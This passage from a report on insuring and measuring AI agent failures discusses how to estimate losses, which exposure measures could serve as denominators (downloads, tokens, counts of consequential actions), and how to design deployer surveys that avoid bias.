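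Analysts can fit a curve to the losses above a threshold and extend it downwards to guess at the smaller ones, but this works only if small losses follow the same pattern as large ones. They could not infer 960 losses of $5,000 from a single $2 million loss. It is safer to estimate the two groups separately, using a sample of the small losses and a complete record of the large ones pooled across many companies.

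### How much work do agents do?

Turning a corrected count of agent failures into a rate requires a measure of how much agents are used. Aviation has a good measure of exposure to bird strikes because airports count take-offs and landings, and 62% of strikes occur as aircraft arrive and 34% as they depart. Miles flown would be a worse denominator, since aircraft fly most of those miles high above the birds.

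The equivalent for agents would be the number of times they take an action that can cause damage, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. No public count exists. The nearest large study is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The tools come in bundles called servers, and 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures.

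The study is a good guide to what agents are becoming able to do. Tools that change something, instead of just reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so an insurer could reasonably expect wrong payments to become more common.

Downloads are a poor denominator for failures, though, as Stein largely accepts. A download counts once whether the tool then runs a million times or never. A coding agent that sets up a fresh virtual machine for each task may download the same tool every time, while a company that keeps a local copy may download it only once. Tools that run on somebody else's server may not appear at all. Downloads also overrepresent developers. IT tools made up 90% of downloads, compared with 80% of the uses recorded by Smithery, a registry.

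Monthly downloads grew 175-fold in about a year, from 80,000 to 14 million. If reported failures had grown tenfold in that time, failures per download would have fallen by 94%, and agents would have seemed far safer. Most of that fall could be due to people installing more often.

AI companies and platforms publish usage studies of their own, which Stein compares.

| Service | What the study counts | Share for computing tasks |
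|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, through which other software uses its models | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models | Tokens | 58% |
| Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser | Queries | 30.4% |

These figures show what people use the services for, but they can't serve as denominators without the totals, and nobody can add queries to tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A count of users doesn't help much either. Matias and Zhang mention that Muse, Meta's system for agents, quickly passed four million users after its release in September 2026, but that total includes both people who tried it once and people whose agents work all night.

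Trout and colleagues favour volume measures such as tokens, but the number of tokens per task changes with the model. If a new model uses three times as many tokens per task and makes as many mistakes, its failure rate per token falls by two-thirds. Much of the volume also comes from uses other than agents. On OpenRouter, agents' use of tools accounted for only about 15% of tokens by late 2025.

Action counts would be better than any of these. Software that connects an agent to a payment system or a database already handles each request, so its operator could count payments and deletions without keeping their contents. Actions through a web browser are harder to classify because a click may open a page or place an order. Much of the growth is in browser and computer-control tools, so part of the exposure would still have to be estimated.

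### Asking the companies that use agents

A sample survey of deployers could collect losses and exposure from the same companies, including failures that no reporting law covers and no journalist hears about. It would ask each company how many tasks its agents ran last month, how many of those failed and caused a loss, how many hours people spent on repairs, and how much money it lost. The survey would also include companies with no failures, which a register of incidents leaves out.

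Surveys also pick up safeguards that download counts miss. In one survey of 306 practitioners cited by Stein, 68% of those deploying agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limit helps to explain a failure rate, so a reader would want to know if it later rose to a hundred steps.

Surveys are weakest at measuring rare, large losses. Suppose one deployer in 1,000 has a $2 million loss each year, an average of $2,000 per deployer. A random sample of 400 would have about a 67% chance of including no such loss. If it included one, the sample average would be $5,000. Surveys are best at estimating the small, common losses that a high reporting threshold would exclude, while insurers and mandatory reports are better at catching the rare, large ones. A survey could ask about small losses over the past month, before people forget them, and about large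 ones over several years.

Existing surveys are too small or too vague to estimate how much goes unreported. Only 86 of the 306 practitioners surveyed had deployed agents. If 10% of a random sample of 86 reported a loss, the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. Many user surveys also don't separate agents from chatbots, as Stein points out, so they are nearly useless for estimating how often agents fail.

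The survey of insurance professionals in the previous section may also have counted one loss several times, because respondents could have had the same client in mind. Researchers surveying deployers have to count each company once and ask how many failures it had, not just whether it had any.

Surveys by vendors need extra caution. A company that sells protection for agents benefits from frightening results, and its customers may have bought the product because something had already gone wrong. A company that sells agents benefits from reassuring results and can survey its satisfied users. A national statistics office would be a better choice, because it can draw a random sample from its list of businesses and has experience keeping answers confidential. It would still have to follow up with companies that don't reply. A firm that has just lost its database may be too busy to respond, or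 its lawyers may advise against it, and a survey without such firms would understate the cost of agent failures.
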